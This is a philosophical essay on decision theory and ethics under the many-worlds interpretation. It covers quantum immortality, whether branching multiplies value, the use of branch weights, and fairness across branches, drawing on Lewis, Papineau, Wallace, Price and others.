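Philosophers have used an imaginary lethal gamble to test whether concern should depend on having a successor. The case is meant only for testing rules for valuing outcomes. In it, death is instantaneous and nobody else is affected, conditions that real dangers don't meet.

A person has a welfare of 50. If she takes the gamble, she dies on branches with a total weight of 1/2, and her welfare rises to 60 on the rest. If she counts death as 0, the weighted-mean rule gives

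1/2 × 60 + 1/2 × 0 = 30

against 50 for declining, so she should decline. Someone might instead argue that she has no successor on the fatal branches and should leave them out. The remaining weight is 1/2, and after rescaling it to 1 the gamble is worth

(1/2 × 60) / (1/2) = 60

against 50, which favours accepting. The idea behind this second calculation, that a person in a branching world should always expect to survive because she survives on some branch, goes by the name of quantum immortality. *The Costs of Rejecting Quantum Immortality* traces the thought experiment to the physicist Euan Squires and counts the cosmologist Max Tegmark among those who accept its implications.

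The best-known philosophical treatment of the idea is David Lewis's "How Many Lives Has Schrödinger's Cat?", a 2001 lecture published in 2004. The title refers to Erwin Schrödinger's imaginary cat, which is alive on one branch and dead on another. Lewis argued that if quantum states never collapse, people should divide their expectations among future experiences in proportion to branch weight. On his view, because being dead is not an experience, people should not expect it at all, and should divide all their expectation among the branches where they survive.

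Lewis thought this was bad news, because on most branches where a person escapes death, she is still harmed. In a passage that *Many worlds* (2011) quotes, he wrote that one should mostly expect "cumulative deterioration that stops just short of death". Papineau reports that Lewis took this as a reason to wish the theory false, which is different from a reason to believe it false.

### The premise in the second calculation

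The figure of 60 correctly measures how well off her successors will be, given that she has any. It is no use for comparing the two acts, because her successors are in branches with all of the weight if she declines but only half if she accepts. Rescaling removes that difference before the comparison. A hospital would make the same mistake if it judged an operation by the average health of the patients who survived it.

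The result of the second calculation also doesn't depend on the total weight of the branches where she dies. If she died in branches with 99.9% of the weight instead of half, the calculation would become (0.001 × 60) / 0.001, which is still 60. Even the slightest improvement for the survivors would justify any loss of life that left a survivor in some branch.

Papineau, in *Why you don't want to get in the box with Schrödinger's cat*, calls the error "premature renormalization". He was answering Peter J. Lewis's 2000 argument that the many-minds interpretation, a close relative of Everett's, recommends taking such gambles. After the event, a survivor rightly gives her own survival a probability of 1, because she is on a branch where it has happened. Before the event, survival has a weight of 1/2 relative to the branch where she is choosing. Papineau sees no reason to use the later number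 at the earlier time. Nobody does this with an ordinary bet. The comfortable pensioner's certainty that the device read "up" doesn't mean the doctor should have been certain of it when he placed his stake.

The second calculation therefore needs the extra premise that outcomes matter to a person only if she has a successor to experience them. Papineau contrasts this with the premise that outcomes count in proportion to their probability whether or not she is there to experience them. That alternative gives the answer 30. Papineau then looks for a reason to prefer the first premise.

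One candidate is the idea that only experiences have value, so death is neither good nor bad. Papineau objects that a person can care whether a secret garden flourishes after her death, even if nobody will ever see it. More importantly, choices depend on comparisons. If the life she would have had is worth 50, losing it makes things worse for her, whether or not she feels the loss. A utility of 0 has no special meaning, because adding 100 to every utility changes 30 against 50 into 130 against 150, and the same option is still better. Also, if death didn't count because nobody experiences it, a person with a single future could ignore a 50% risk of death too.

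Another possibility is that the fatal branch doesn't exist. In some versions of the many-minds interpretation, the quantum state divides into branches only if there are conscious observers, so a future without observers might not form a branch. In the Everett interpretation, however, decoherence produces branches whether or not anyone is alive.

Papineau (2004), in *David Lewis and Schrödinger's Cat*, answers Lewis and argues that the Everett interpretation has a coherent account of probability, and a better one than the orthodox interpretation has. Mallah (2009), in *Many-Worlds Interpretations Can Not Imply 'Quantum Immortality'*, also rejects the inference. He attributes it to a misunderstanding of how probabilities relate to a deterministic theory, and considers the fallacy common enough to need a rebuttal.

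Lewis's remark about experience is true but doesn't support his conclusion. *Expecting Immortality* (2007) suggests that a person can have a negative expectation, in which she doesn't expect any further experiences. Patients do something similar before a general anaesthetic, when they expect to experience nothing for several hours. The same essay notes that if someone lives on briefly before dying, that branch should receive its own share of her expectations. This creates a serious problem for the rescaling rule. If the person in the gamble has one more second of life on the fatal branches, she has successors there, their future welfare is close to 0, and the gamble is worth about 30. If that second shrinks to nothing, the gamble's value jumps to 60. A negligible physical change therefore doubles the gamble's value, which violates the continuity that Wallace requires of rational preferences.

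### What it costs to reject quantum immortality

*The Costs of Rejecting Quantum Immortality* argues that these answers are less secure than they look for Everettians who believe in the quantum state and little else, and who are reductionists about persons in Parfit's sense. Its targets are the physicist Sean Carroll, Wallace and perhaps Papineau. The paper accepts that mortalists, its term for people who reject quantum immortality, have a tenable position, but argues that this position requires assumptions that reductionists don't want.

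According to the paper, Papineau's complaint about premature renormalization is sound only if there is already an objective probability of 1/2 before the event. But the dispute is about how weights should guide a person's expectations. The complaint would succeed if each person were on one branch from the start and didn't know which. But then, the paper argues, something must distinguish her from a perfect duplicate on another branch. It takes this to be a bare fact about who she is, independent of all her qualities, and reductionists deny that there are such facts.

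This first problem is smaller than the paper suggests. Two lives that match until noon and then differ are not perfect duplicates, because one is longer than the other. On the divergence view, the later stages are enough to tell the two people apart. A person may still not know which life is hers, but that is ignorance of her location, which reductionists already accept in other cases. The overlap view is less helpful, because Lewis defined persons by their longest chains of connected stages. An instantly fatal branch adds no stage to the chain, so the gamble involves only one person, and she survives. A mortalist who prefers overlap therefore has to assign a person to each branch, including those on which her life has ended.

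Reductionists also do not need to posit a separate person for each branch. If the woman declines, she has successors on branches that together carry the full weight, all psychologically continuous with her and with a welfare of 50. If she accepts, the successors on half of that weight will never exist. On Parfit's view, she has a reason to care about each successor she could have, and so to mind losing them. The paper describes the fatal outcome as only a failure to divide, with continuity unbroken, but continuity on one branch does not replace the life she would have had on the other.

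The paper's deeper objection is that this reply relies on a value judgement. It distinguishes between asking what will happen and asking where one's successors will find themselves. Someone who cares only about the second question treats the fatal branches as irrelevant rather than scoring them as 0. The paper compares her to a person who asks what home she could give a child if she had one, and who can ignore the futures in which she has no child. The Deutsch–Wallace proof does not show that she is wrong, because it starts from a list of rewards and she denies that her own death belongs on the list. A mortalist would need a further axiom about which outcomes a rational person must value to call her irrational. The paper notes that Wallace himself did not claim to have a conclusive argument against her.

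A mortalist can concede most of this. The comparison with the child even helps him, because knowing that a child would have a good home doesn't settle whether to have the child. He also doesn't have to claim that his values are the only rational ones. People had preferences about death before they heard of branching, and the utilities of 50 and 0 express how much they want to go on living. Learning that all outcomes occur gives them no reason to drop either utility. Carroll appeals to such values when he says that the prospect of sudden oblivion is upsetting in itself, and that a branch containing it is as real as any other. He also argues that one successor's gains cannot compensate another for his losses. That argument is riskier for an Everettian, because it would also count against using the weighted mean in everyday bets.

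The paper expects this retreat to ordinary values and tries to show that they favour the other side. It imagines a civilization that depends on reactors which, according to well-tested physics, destroy it on almost all of its branches every few minutes. On the remaining branches, decades pass without incident, fear fades, and more and more people expect to survive. The author concludes that people could live with a belief in quantum immortality, and responds to the charge of bias by arguing that livability is a fair test when nothing else settles the matter. But the story follows only the survivors, who would see the same calm decades whichever attitude was right. People can also get used to a danger without becoming indifferent to it, as those who live beside a volcano do.

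Papineau denies that a survivor of the gamble would have gained any evidence for the Everett interpretation, since her survival was no more likely on that theory than on its rivals. *The Costs of Rejecting Quantum Immortality* replies that for a reductionist "I am the survivor" is a tautology, because nobody on the fatal branches can think it. It adds that Papineau's reasoning would also rule out explaining why the universe can support life by supposing that there are many universes, most of them lifeless. Carroll, Wallace and Papineau have all been sympathetic to such explanations.

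A reductionist can treat the two cases differently because the survivor remembers a time when her survival had a weight of 1/2 on one theory and a chance of 1/2 on the other, while nobody remembers a time before the universe had its present laws. Memory is part of psychological continuity, so she can take the earlier situation into account without relying on any bare fact about who she is. Her evidence then favors neither theory. An onlooker on the same branch would reach the same conclusion, because the event they watched was equally likely on both theories.

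### Other people and real dangers

Even someone who accepted the second calculation could apply it only to her own experiences. *The Costs of Rejecting Quantum Immortality* makes this point and amends the premise to exclude bereavement and everything else she cares about for other reasons. Her family and friends are alive on the branches where she dies and have to live with her death. Those branches have a weight of 1/2, and nothing in the argument allows her to ignore them. If five people each lose 10 units of welfare on those branches, their expected loss is 1/2 × 5 × 10 = 25. That outweighs the 10 units she claims to gain, even without counting the loss of her own life.

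The assumption that death is instant also fails. Illnesses and accidents usually leave a person injured, frightened or in decline for some time before she dies, and during that time she is a successor whose welfare should be counted. They also leave many survivors worse off. Suppose a danger kills her in branches with a total weight of 0.5, leaves her badly hurt with a welfare of 10 in branches with a weight of 0.4, and leaves her unharmed with a welfare of 60 in the remaining 0.1. Counting death as zero, the weighted mean is 0.4 × 10 + 0.1 × 60 = 10. If she excludes the fatal branches and rescales the other weights to sum to 1, she gets 10 / 0.5 = 20, which is still far below the 50 she has if she avoids the danger.

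Lewis predicts endless deterioration because he repeats that rescaling for as long as any survivor remains. Without the rescaling, the branches on which someone lingers for centuries keep their tiny weight, and the person can plan for old age and death much as she would if she had only one future.

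## Deciding whether branching multiplies value

People also care how much good there is in the world as a whole. On the total view, a world with twice as many equally good lives is twice as good. If every branching event turns one group of people into two, the amount of good in the world may keep growing, and a benefit may be worth more the later it comes.

### The case for growing value

In *Ethics in Many Worlds*, Moorhouse argues that more good lives are better and that branching creates more lives, so an event matters more if it happens later, when more people experience it. This would have the opposite effect to the discounting economists often use, which makes a benefit count for less the further off it is. Moorhouse warns that he knows little of the physics and expects to be wrong.

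Suppose for simplicity that the world splits once a day into two branches of equal weight. A woman can book her friend a five-hour spa visit today or a two-hour one in ten days, at the same price. The friend will enjoy every hour equally, and the visit will have no lasting effects. In ten days there will be 2¹⁰ = 1,024 copies of the friend. If each copy counts fully, the later visit provides 1,024 × 2 = 2,048 hours of enjoyment, against 5 today. Even an 18-second visit in ten days would be better than five hours now. If each copy instead counts in proportion to her branch's weight of 1/1,024, the later visit is worth 1,024 × (1/1,024) × 2 = 2 hours, so today's visit is better.

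The same applies to harms. If a dentist can do an hour-long procedure today or a half-hour one in ten days, and the number of branches doubles each day, waiting leads to 512 hours of discomfort instead of one. In reality, branching happens far more often, so the effect would be much larger. People would also have reason to keep postponing benefits. If the spa keeps its offer open, two hours tomorrow are always worth twice as much as two hours today, so the friend never goes.

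Eric Schwitzgebel goes further in *How to Create Immensely Valuable New Worlds by Donning Your Sunglasses* (2018), arguing that if new worlds add value, people should try to cause more branching. A photon that meets a polarized lens may or may not pass through, and Schwitzgebel estimates that wearing sunglasses on a beach exposes the lenses to about 10¹⁸ extra photons per second. If each photon splits the world in two, a second on the beach creates 2 to the power of 10¹⁸ new worlds, which would outweigh anything a charity could achieve. He sees no reason to think that the world will split equally often whatever people do. He does not appear to want anyone to follow this advice, since he says he felt so bad about the argument that he gave money to Oxfam. In the comments, he says the argument shows what follows from taking a certain kind of talk about splitting worlds seriously.

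Wallace discusses these questions in an interview, *David Wallace on the many-worlds theory of quantum mechanics and its implications* (Wiblin and Harris, 2021). One of his replies is that random events all over the universe cause so much branching that nobody can really influence the amount. This would be a weak reply if people could count branches, because one extra two-way split of the whole world would double the number of branches whether there were ten before or 10¹⁰⁰. Wallace relies more on his usual argument that there is no definite number of branches.

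### Whether there are more lives later

Moorhouse expects this reply and answers that people are imprecise patterns even in a world with one future. His argument requires more minds tomorrow than today, but not an exact count. A forest can have more trees than last year even if nobody can say exactly where a bush becomes a tree.

The comparison helps him only if the vagueness is limited. On any one way of describing the branches, their number seems to grow, but the rate of growth depends on the description. If the woman uses a coarse description with a single split in ten days, the later visit is worth 2 × 2 = 4, which is less than 5. If she uses one with a split every day, it is worth 2 × 2¹⁰ = 2,048. Both describe the same physical process, and she has no reason under the total view to prefer either. So she cannot tell which visit to book, even if she is sure that the number of lives is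 growing.

A different problem, raised by a commenter on Moorhouse's essay, is that the quantum state probably already contains a tiny amount of every possible situation, so the passage of time creates no new situations containing a given person and no new weight. Saunders's objection to the worst-branch and best-branch rules rests on the same point. We can say that the number of lives grows only if we ignore the parts of the state whose weight is below some threshold. But if the threshold is 1/1,000, at most 1,000 branches can count, because the weights sum to one. There would be 512 copies of the friend on the ninth day, but on the tenth day all 1,024 would fall below the threshold and none would count.

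Moorhouse also mentions the view that the worlds were distinct all along, like the threads of a rope that frays at one end. Vinding defends a version of this view in *Why the Many-Worlds Interpretation May Not Have Significant Ethical Implications*. He quotes Tegmark's claim that the number of universes does not increase over time, because there is a vast but finite number of distinguishable universes and an observer passes from one to the next. Vinding also draws on proposals that identify quantum branches with distant regions of a very large universe. On these proposals, some regions contain people whose history has matched ours exactly so far. Fewer of them match as time passes, but no new regions appear.

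If the worlds were distinct all along, 1,024 copies of the friend already exist today. A visit today is then worth 1,024 × 5 = 5,120 and a visit in ten days 1,024 × 2 = 2,048, so she should go today. But the physics fits overlapping worlds equally well, and in that case there is only one friend today. If there is no fact about which description is right, as Wallace suspects, the total view implies different choices for two descriptions of the same facts.

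In the interview with Wiblin and Harris, Wallace suggests a way to avoid choosing between the descriptions. Suppose he can kick a kitten now or wait ten minutes, by which time there will be a million branches. Either way, he will have kicked a kitten on a million branches, so it makes little difference whether the kick or the branching comes first. Wallace is counting a harm once for every later history that contains it. Someone who thinks that only experiences matter could instead count the pain itself, which one kitten feels if he kicks now and a million feel if he waits. Wallace's reply therefore works better for people who value whole histories than for people who add up moments of pleasure and pain.

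Moorhouse objects to the claim that the lives were there all along. He imagines a conscious machine made of wires, and an engineer who carefully splits every wire and component in two, leaving two working machines and, presumably, two minds. He finds it absurd that both minds were already in the original machine, and more absurd if the engineer keeps splitting the parts. He also imagines a dozen transparent sheets, each printed with the same picture and stacked in perfect alignment. If the stack shows a single picture, perhaps matching worlds contain a single mind until they start to differ. There would then be more minds after a split, even though no world was new. So it matters whether identical lives count once or many times.

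### Whether repeated lives add value

In *Replication Ethics*, Kent (2019) examines that question without quantum branches. Kent imagines several 21-year-olds who are about to die of an illness that has left their brains intact. Scientists can scan their brains and let them live on as computer emulations, which Kent assumes are conscious. The scientists can run N different people once each, or run one of them, Alice, N times. Every run of Alice is identical, including any random events in her surroundings. The runs have no contact with each other or the outside world, so the only reason to create them is the value of the lives themselves.

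If each life has a value V, running Alice's life N times and running N different lives are both worth NV, and running Alice's probably takes fewer resources. Kent discusses two intuitions against choosing it. One, which he calls replication inferiority, is that N runs of Alice are worth less than N different lives. The other, replication futility, is that they are worth no more than a single run. He is inclined towards the first, since he finds a universe with a billion identical Alices less good than one with a billion different people. Replication futility would follow if repeated runs amounted to a single set of experiences, which could be true if consciousness depends only on how a system processes information. Kent notes that one could regard a single computer as several parallel ones by mentally subdividing its wires, so it is hard to say when a life has been repeated.

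Kent extends the argument from identical lives to nearly identical ones. Suppose that in one run Alice briefly sees a patch of color in a slightly different shade. This should hardly affect the value of anything, so if an exact copy adds nothing, a copy with a small difference can add very little.

To find out what people think, Mallah suggests asking whether they would rather relive exactly the same moments or die. After discussing this with people who accept the reasoning behind quantum immortality, he concluded that they all really did want a greater total amount of consciousness. Kent says he would feel at most muted gratitude if he were promised that somebody would repeat a year of his life exactly. He quotes a passage in which Parfit noted that a person who divides in two gains twice as many years of life, yet concluded that division is about as good as ordinary survival. Kent points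 out that Parfit never explained why the extra years count for so little.

Just after a split, two branches may differ only in the position of a pointer. If near-identical copies add almost no value, the 1,024 later spa visits are together worth little more than one, and the friend should go today. This answer doesn't require weighting the branches. But Schwitzgebel observes that worlds diverge after they split, and small differences can grow until the weather and people's lives have changed. Value would then grow with the variety of lives instead of their number. Counting value this way also conflicts with the claim that the worlds were distinct all along. If matching lives count once, today's visit is worth 5 even if 1,024 copies of the friend enjoy it, while the later visits are worth up to 2,048 if they differ enough to count separately.

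Replication futility has a worse consequence in a branching world, where almost every life that a person could create or save already occurs on some branch. If another instance adds nothing, it does not matter whether anyone creates or saves that life here. The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky draws a more limited conclusion in *For The People Who Are Still Alive*. Since he came to believe that the world is large enough to contain most possible people somewhere, he has cared less about creating many people and more about the welfare of those already alive. Someone who is not created here may still exist elsewhere. But a cured version of a sick patient also exists somewhere, and that is no reason to leave her ill. So Yudkowsky needs a further reason to treat creating people differently from helping them. One candidate is that the patient is here and will suffer if nobody treats her, whereas nobody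 here is worse off if a possible person is never born.

### Averages across branches

Moorhouse notes that the average view would avoid the growth of value. The friend's copies, for example, enjoy an average of five hours if they go today and two if they wait. Moorhouse quotes Yudkowsky as saying that the average view looks "a lot more attractive" in a branching world, but does not consider avoiding the growth a good reason to adopt the view, which has strange implications of its own.

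Branching can also change the average unless all branches multiply at the same rate. Suppose the doctor who bet his pension has two successors, a comfortable man with a welfare of 80 and a poor one with a welfare of 20, and each successor counts once. If an irrelevant event splits the comfortable man's branch in two, the average rises from 50 to 60. The average view is therefore unstable in the same way as branch counting, and it needs weights too.

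*Average utilitarianism must be correct?* argues that a person who maximizes expected utility already treats her possible future selves as an average utilitarian treats a population. If all those selves exist on different branches, the comparison is almost literal. But this does not show that the average view is right about populations, because a total utilitarian can add up the welfare within each branch and then average the totals by branch weight. Suppose a child with a welfare of 50 is born on every branch and nobody else is affected. By this method, the world is better by 50, whereas on the average view it is worse if everyone else has a welfare of 60.

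### Weight as a measure of how much a life counts

Weighting lives goes further than weighting outcomes when making a choice, because it means that a life on a branch of weight 0.1 adds a tenth as much to the world's value as the same life would on a branch of weight 1. The usual basis for this is Vaidman's measure of existence, which he describes in *Many-Worlds Interpretation of Quantum Mechanics* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2002). A world's measure of existence is its branch weight, and a person's is the sum of the measures of all the worlds where she exists. *Many Retrocausal Worlds* (2025) describes a branch's measure as the amount of reality it occupies, and notes that Vaidman has to add the measure to the theory as a postulate.

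Since splitting conserves total weight, the friend's 1,024 copies together count as one person. Vaidman contrasts branching with ordinary duplication in *All is Psi* (2016). If somebody built copies of the Earth, each would have a measure of 1, because an ordinary planet either exists or does not. On this approach, three Earths in the same world have three times the value of one, but if one Earth branches into three, the total value stays the same.

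| How lives count | Five hours today | Two hours in ten days |
|---|---|---|
| Each copy fully, starting with one today | 5 | 2,048 |
| Each copy fully, with all of them distinct today | 5,120 | 2,048 |
| Near-identical copies once | 5 | about 2 |
| By weight | 5 | 2 |

Weights also avoid the difficulty with the number of branches, and Wallace told Wiblin and Harris that weights help with infinity. If an infinite universe contains infinitely many identical Earths, equal weights for them cannot sum to one, and any unequal weights would be arbitrary. Branches already have weights that sum to one, however many branches there are. Wallace grants that this only supplies the mathematics and does not explain why weight should matter morally.

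### Why a life in a thin branch should count for less

Vaidman's own account contains the best reason to doubt that a branch's value should depend on its measure of existence. He writes in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, "I do not directly experience the measure of my existence", and adds that things look equally bright to him however small that measure is. *On Schizophrenic Experiences of the Neutron* makes the same point about a neutron whose state divides between two paths through a device. Any measurement on one path gives the same result as for an undivided neutron.

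Like Khawaja, Moorhouse thinks that an experience matters for what it is like, so he quotes Vaidman's remark against weighting lives. Our branch is also far thinner than yesterday's, but few people would conclude that their welfare has lost nearly all its value overnight. Schwitzgebel asks whether someone who learns that a hugely improbable event has just happened should think her world is now worth much less.

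Weight does make a physical difference. Vaidman imagines a being who can make whole branches interfere. A measurement has produced one branch of weight 1/3, with result A, and another of weight 2/3, with result B. The observers on both branches are about to repeat the measurement. The being could arrange for the observer on the lower-weight branch to have no future with result A, but could not do this to the observer on the higher-weight branch. But no such being is acting on the branches, and this difference doesn't make either observer's pain milder.

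Kent imagines a universe whose inhabitants also branch, but where all pleasures and pains are three times as intense on one type of branch. The inhabitants have an obvious reason to care three times as much about what happens on those branches, because people there feel more. Quantum weight provides no such reason, because it doesn't change how intensely people feel.

One answer is that weight belongs with the number of lives and not with their quality. A commenter on Moorhouse's essay suggests that the measure generalizes what it means to count experiences. When a utilitarian multiplies the value of an experience by the number of people who have it, the number is not part of the experience. A person with a headache feels the same whether she is the only one or a million others have the same headache, yet on the total view a million headaches are a million times as bad. So the fact that nobody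 feels the weight of her branch cannot by itself show that weight is irrelevant to the total. Mallah writes the total in this form:

total utility = sum over branches and people of (measure of the person on that branch) × (quality of her life there)

If everyone is in the same world and has a measure of 1, the formula gives the ordinary total. It gives a different total only when people are on different branches.

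Critics can reply that numbers matter because each additional person has her own life and her own claim to be spared pain, whereas a branch contains one doctor whether its weight is 0.9 or 0.1. In *Quantum Theory and Determinism* (2014), Vaidman turns weights into numbers of branches much as Sebens and Carroll do, by adding measurements until all the branches have equal weight. Here that would produce nine doctors who saw "up" and one who saw "down". But this supports weighting the original branches only if the extra measurements did not change the value of anything, which is the point in dispute. The analogy with counting answers the objection that people would have to feel weight for it to matter, but it does not prove that weight is the right thing to count.

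Moorhouse's worry that our lives are losing value has a more complete answer. Wallace told Wiblin and Harris that whether the total stays at one or grows makes no difference to any choice, because it only rescales all the utilities. On the tenth day, a copy of the friend may have a choice between five hours and two. She can value them at 5/1,024 and 2/1,024, or at 5 and 2. Everything she can affect is on her own branch or branches that develop from it, so her low weight reduces the value of all her options by the same factor. Someone who learns of an improbable event therefore has as much reason to help the people around her as before. Weights affect choices only when a person can influence several branches of different weights, as the patient can before the device fires.

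People who weight their own branches also have a reason to weight other people's. Suppose the patient accepts the treatment because the weighted mean favours it. A doctor who decides for her but counts the two branches equally would refuse it. He would be overruling her for her own good, even though he agrees with her about the physics and about how good each outcome would be for her.

In the comments on Schwitzgebel's post, a reader named Carl uses the weights to argue that splitting cannot double value. Suppose a branch divides into A and B with equal weights, and B later divides equally into C and D. Beforehand, anyone who accepts the Born rule should care as much about happiness on A as on B, and twice as much about happiness on A as on C. If B's split doubled the total, it would have to double the value of A as well, though nothing has happened to A. Schwitzgebel replies that a person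 might separately value the new world that the split creates, say at $10 per world, without the split doubling the value of anyone's happiness. He does not see how anyone could get such a person to accept a series of bets that guarantees a loss.

If Schwitzgebel is right, wanting more worlds is coherent, and weighting lives is a value judgement that consistency alone does not require. But valuing each extra world at $10 can guide action only if there is a definite number of worlds. The Everett interpretation does not provide one, so his reply depends on the physicist Bryce DeWitt's older picture of it, from 1970, in which worlds keep splitting into distinct copies and can be counted.

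### The wager on many worlds

A person who finds the weights convincing may still be unsure of them. Moorhouse argues that a small credence in many worlds is enough to make the multiplied value dominate that person's decisions, as in Pascal's wager, where a small chance of an infinite reward is supposed to outweigh everything else. Schwitzgebel says a credence of 0.001% might be enough to favour the beach over giving to charity.

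Suppose the woman who is booking the spa visit has a credence of 0.001 that each copy of her friend counts fully, and 0.999 that copies count by weight. A delay of ten days is not quite long enough for the wager, because two hours then score 0.001 × 2,048 + 0.999 × 2, or about 4.05. After twenty days there are 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 copies, and two hours score

0.001 × 2,097,152 + 0.999 × 2 ≈ 2,099

against 5 for today. Reducing her credence only postpones the result. If it is one in a trillion, the later visit wins after 41 days.

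This calculation sets the value of an hour today at 1 on both hypotheses. She could instead set the value of an hour that all the friend's copies enjoy in twenty days at 1 on both. If copies count fully, two hours in twenty days are then worth 2, and five hours today are worth only 5/1,048,576. Today's visit scores almost exactly 0.999 × 5 = 4.995, and the later one scores 2.

| Hour with the same value on both hypotheses | Five hours today | Two hours in twenty days |
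|---|---|---|
| An hour today | 5 | about 2,099 |
| An hour for every copy in twenty days | about 4.995 | 2 |

The two rows differ only in the exchange rate between the two scales. Her credences are the same in both, and each hypothesis ranks the two visits the same way. Wallace's remarks in the interview with Wiblin and Harris explain why she is free to change the exchange rate. If utility is only a tool for ranking acts, its absolute scale has no meaning, and switching to a unit a thousand times smaller does not create a thousand times more happiness. Neither hypothesis specifies how its units compare with the other's. She might choose today as the common point because it seems natural, but in ten days that day would seem just as natural, and choosing it would change her scale by a factor of 1,024.

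This reply works for someone who is unsure how branching affects value. Moorhouse and Schwitzgebel consider someone who is unsure about the physics. If she is certain that every copy counts fully, she has a single scale of value, on which an hour of one person's enjoyment is worth the same whether or not the world branches. She cannot rescale one hypothesis without giving up that conviction. The wager then requires her to have a small credence in a physical theory with a definite number of worlds, and she can hardly rule such a theory out completely. She must either accept the wager or deny that tiny credences in enormous stakes should govern what she does. People who have never heard of branching also have to decide whether such credences should govern their actions.

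Even if she accepts the wager, it may not give her a reason to go to the beach. Another commenter on Schwitzgebel's post points to Lewis's prediction that conscious beings survive in ever worse condition on some branches. If most of the extra lives are like that, creating more worlds is a disaster, and the commenter advises throwing the sunglasses away. If she lets a credence of 0.001% in good new worlds decide the matter, she has to consider her credence in bad ones too. Whether she should wear the sunglasses then depends on which of these two very small credences is larger.

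## Handling inequality and risk across branches

Weighting lives by their branches determines how much each life adds to a total, but people also care about how welfare varies between lives. A gamble exposes a person to risk if the world has one future, but if the world branches, it makes some people better off and others worse off, and all of them exist. Price argues that choosing among gambles then means distributing welfare within a group, and that a fair distribution need not have the largest weighted sum of welfare.

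Suppose one act gives a woman's successors a welfare of 5 on every branch. A gamble gives them 0 on branches with a total weight of 1/2 and 11 on the rest. The gamble has the higher weighted mean (1/2 × 0 + 1/2 × 11 = 5.5). Someone who gives priority to the worse off could average the square roots of the welfare levels instead, so that an extra unit counts for more when a person has little. The equal act then scores √5 ≈ 2.24 and the gamble scores 1/2 × √0 + 1/2 × √11 ≈ 1.66, so by this measure she should choose the equal act.

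### The man in the other ward

Price imagines losing a leg to a shark at Bondi Beach. Surgeons offer to make a mirror-image copy of his remaining leg and attach it, and he would accept the small risk of losing the other leg or dying. On the way to the clinic, he learns that the surgeons will actually copy his whole body, take the good leg from the copy and give it to him. A twin with no legs will wake up in another ward, and the staff will respond to his complaints by showing him the consent form. Price is now far less willing, even if he knows that he will certainly be the one with two legs, or that the other ward is on a branch of very low weight.

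If the world has one future and the original operation succeeds, nobody has lost both legs, so there is nobody to pity. Even before the operation, Price could largely ignore the legless man because he was confident the man would never exist. If the world branches, he can't have that confidence, however low the branch's weight, because the man on that branch is certain to exist and suffer. Price concludes that anyone who discounts this suffering needs some other reason.

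Price suggests that people in a branching world might set a baseline and not knowingly let any successor fall below it in exchange for modest gains to others. They might object less to unequal good luck, and buy lottery tickets so that one successor wins the jackpot while the rest lose very little. Price also describes a view he calls Outcome Egalitarianism, on which every outcome with a non-zero weight has the same kind of claim to consideration. Applying this view means comparing outcomes, which doesn't require a definite number of branches.

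The baseline and Outcome Egalitarianism both face the problem that Saunders raised for the worst-branch rule. Even if Price refuses the operation, a successor on some low-weight branch loses his other leg in a traffic accident. To keep everyone else above the baseline, Price would have to ignore branches below some weight, and he has argued that nobody has justified doing that. His objection is stronger if he accepts the weights and disputes only the use of a weighted sum.

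### Whether it matters that the successors are all oneself

Greaves replied to Price at a 2007 panel discussion that distributive justice concerns benefits and burdens for different people, whereas in a branching world all the recipients are the person who chooses. She thinks this makes branching more like ordinary risk. For example, a woman may put herself through a painful year for the sake of ten good ones, but she may not impose the painful year on a stranger.

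Price answers with another story, in which he is making a decision that affects several children and wants to maximize their total happiness. He then learns that he will be reincarnated as one of them. He could start caring only about that child, but rationality doesn't require him to. If he still cares about all of them equally, the news doesn't change his choice. So the fact that he will survive as one of the people affected cannot show that he must use a particular rule.

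This answers a claim about rationality, but being the same person may still matter morally, because people can consent to risks for themselves. *Inequality Penalty*, a forum post, quotes a discussion between the physicist Sean Carroll and Lara Buchak, a philosopher at Princeton, on his podcast. She asked whether he would rather give $1 million to each of 100 possible future Seans, or $1 million to 98 of them, $20 million to one and nothing to the other. Carroll realized that on the many-worlds view all 100 would be actual, and wondered whether he was wrong to think that branching makes no difference to ethics. He later decided that the analysis is the same either way. He said none of the future Seans could complain, because he had made the choice himself.

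The legless twin also remembers signing the form, but Price evidently doesn't think that this settles the matter. Even if it did, it would apply only to gambles that people take with their own successors. When a health minister chooses a treatment for 1,000 patients, the ones who die did not choose it themselves.

### Whether utilities already include the concern

Wallace replies that people can do most of what Price wants without giving up the weighted mean, by assigning more disutility to bad outcomes and less utility to good ones. If 0, 5 and 11 were the woman's utilities in the standard sense, she would prefer the gamble by definition. If she prefers the sure 5, the numbers must measure something else, such as welfare or money, and her utilities may be closer to their square roots. The calculation that favoured equality was therefore an ordinary weighted mean of those utilities. On this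 scale, she values the gamble only as much as a sure welfare of 2.75.

Papineau and Rowe (2023), in *The MWI and Distributive Justice*, agree with this reply. Someone who learns that a fatal plane crash is sure to happen on some branch might reasonably come to value a few days on a beach less relative to avoiding an early death. This changes her utilities but not the branch weights. Wallace allows such a change, though he isn't inclined to make it himself. If a person gives some kinds of suffering infinite disutility, she has to minimize the total weight of the branches where they occur, because they will occur on some branch whatever she does. She can use other considerations only to break ties.

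The reply assumes that attitudes to risk belong in the utility function, which Buchak denies even for a world with one future. According to the episode's page on Mindscape, she argues that it can be rational to go to great lengths to avoid a very bad worst outcome. Two people with the same utilities for money could still give different weight to the worst possibility. With square-root utilities, the unequal gift to the 100 Seans scores 0.98 × √1 + 0.01 × √20 + 0.01 × √0 ≈ 1.02, against 1 for the equal gift. On Buchak's view, Carroll could accept those utilities and still choose equality. But she told him that the choice was up to him because only one possible Sean would be actual. If all 100 exist, he needs a reason based on how to treat a group.

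### Equality between branches as a separate value

Kent lists several strategies that he considers coherent for life in a branching world, including some that compare branches in pairs. One rule of this type is

value = weighted mean − 0.2 × average gap between branches

The average gap is the sum, over every pair of branches, of the difference in their welfare multiplied by both of their weights, counting each pair in both orders. For the gamble between 0 and 11, the average gap is 2 × 1/2 × 1/2 × 11 = 5.5. The average welfare is also 5.5, so the gamble's value is 5.5 − 0.2 × 5.5 = 4.4, and the rule ranks a sure 5 above it.

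No set of utilities for single branches can reproduce this rule in every case. Suppose the woman's successors face the choice only on a branch of weight 0.2, and have a welfare of 0 on the remaining 0.8. Before the branching, a plan to take the sure 5 has a mean of 1 and an average gap of 1.6, so it scores 0.68. A plan to gamble has a mean of 1.1 and an average gap of 1.98, so it scores about 0.70, and she prefers that her successor gamble. But if that successor considers only her own future branches, the sure 5 scores 5 and the gamble scores 4.4, so she refuses to gamble. Wallace's axioms rule out this kind of conflict over time.

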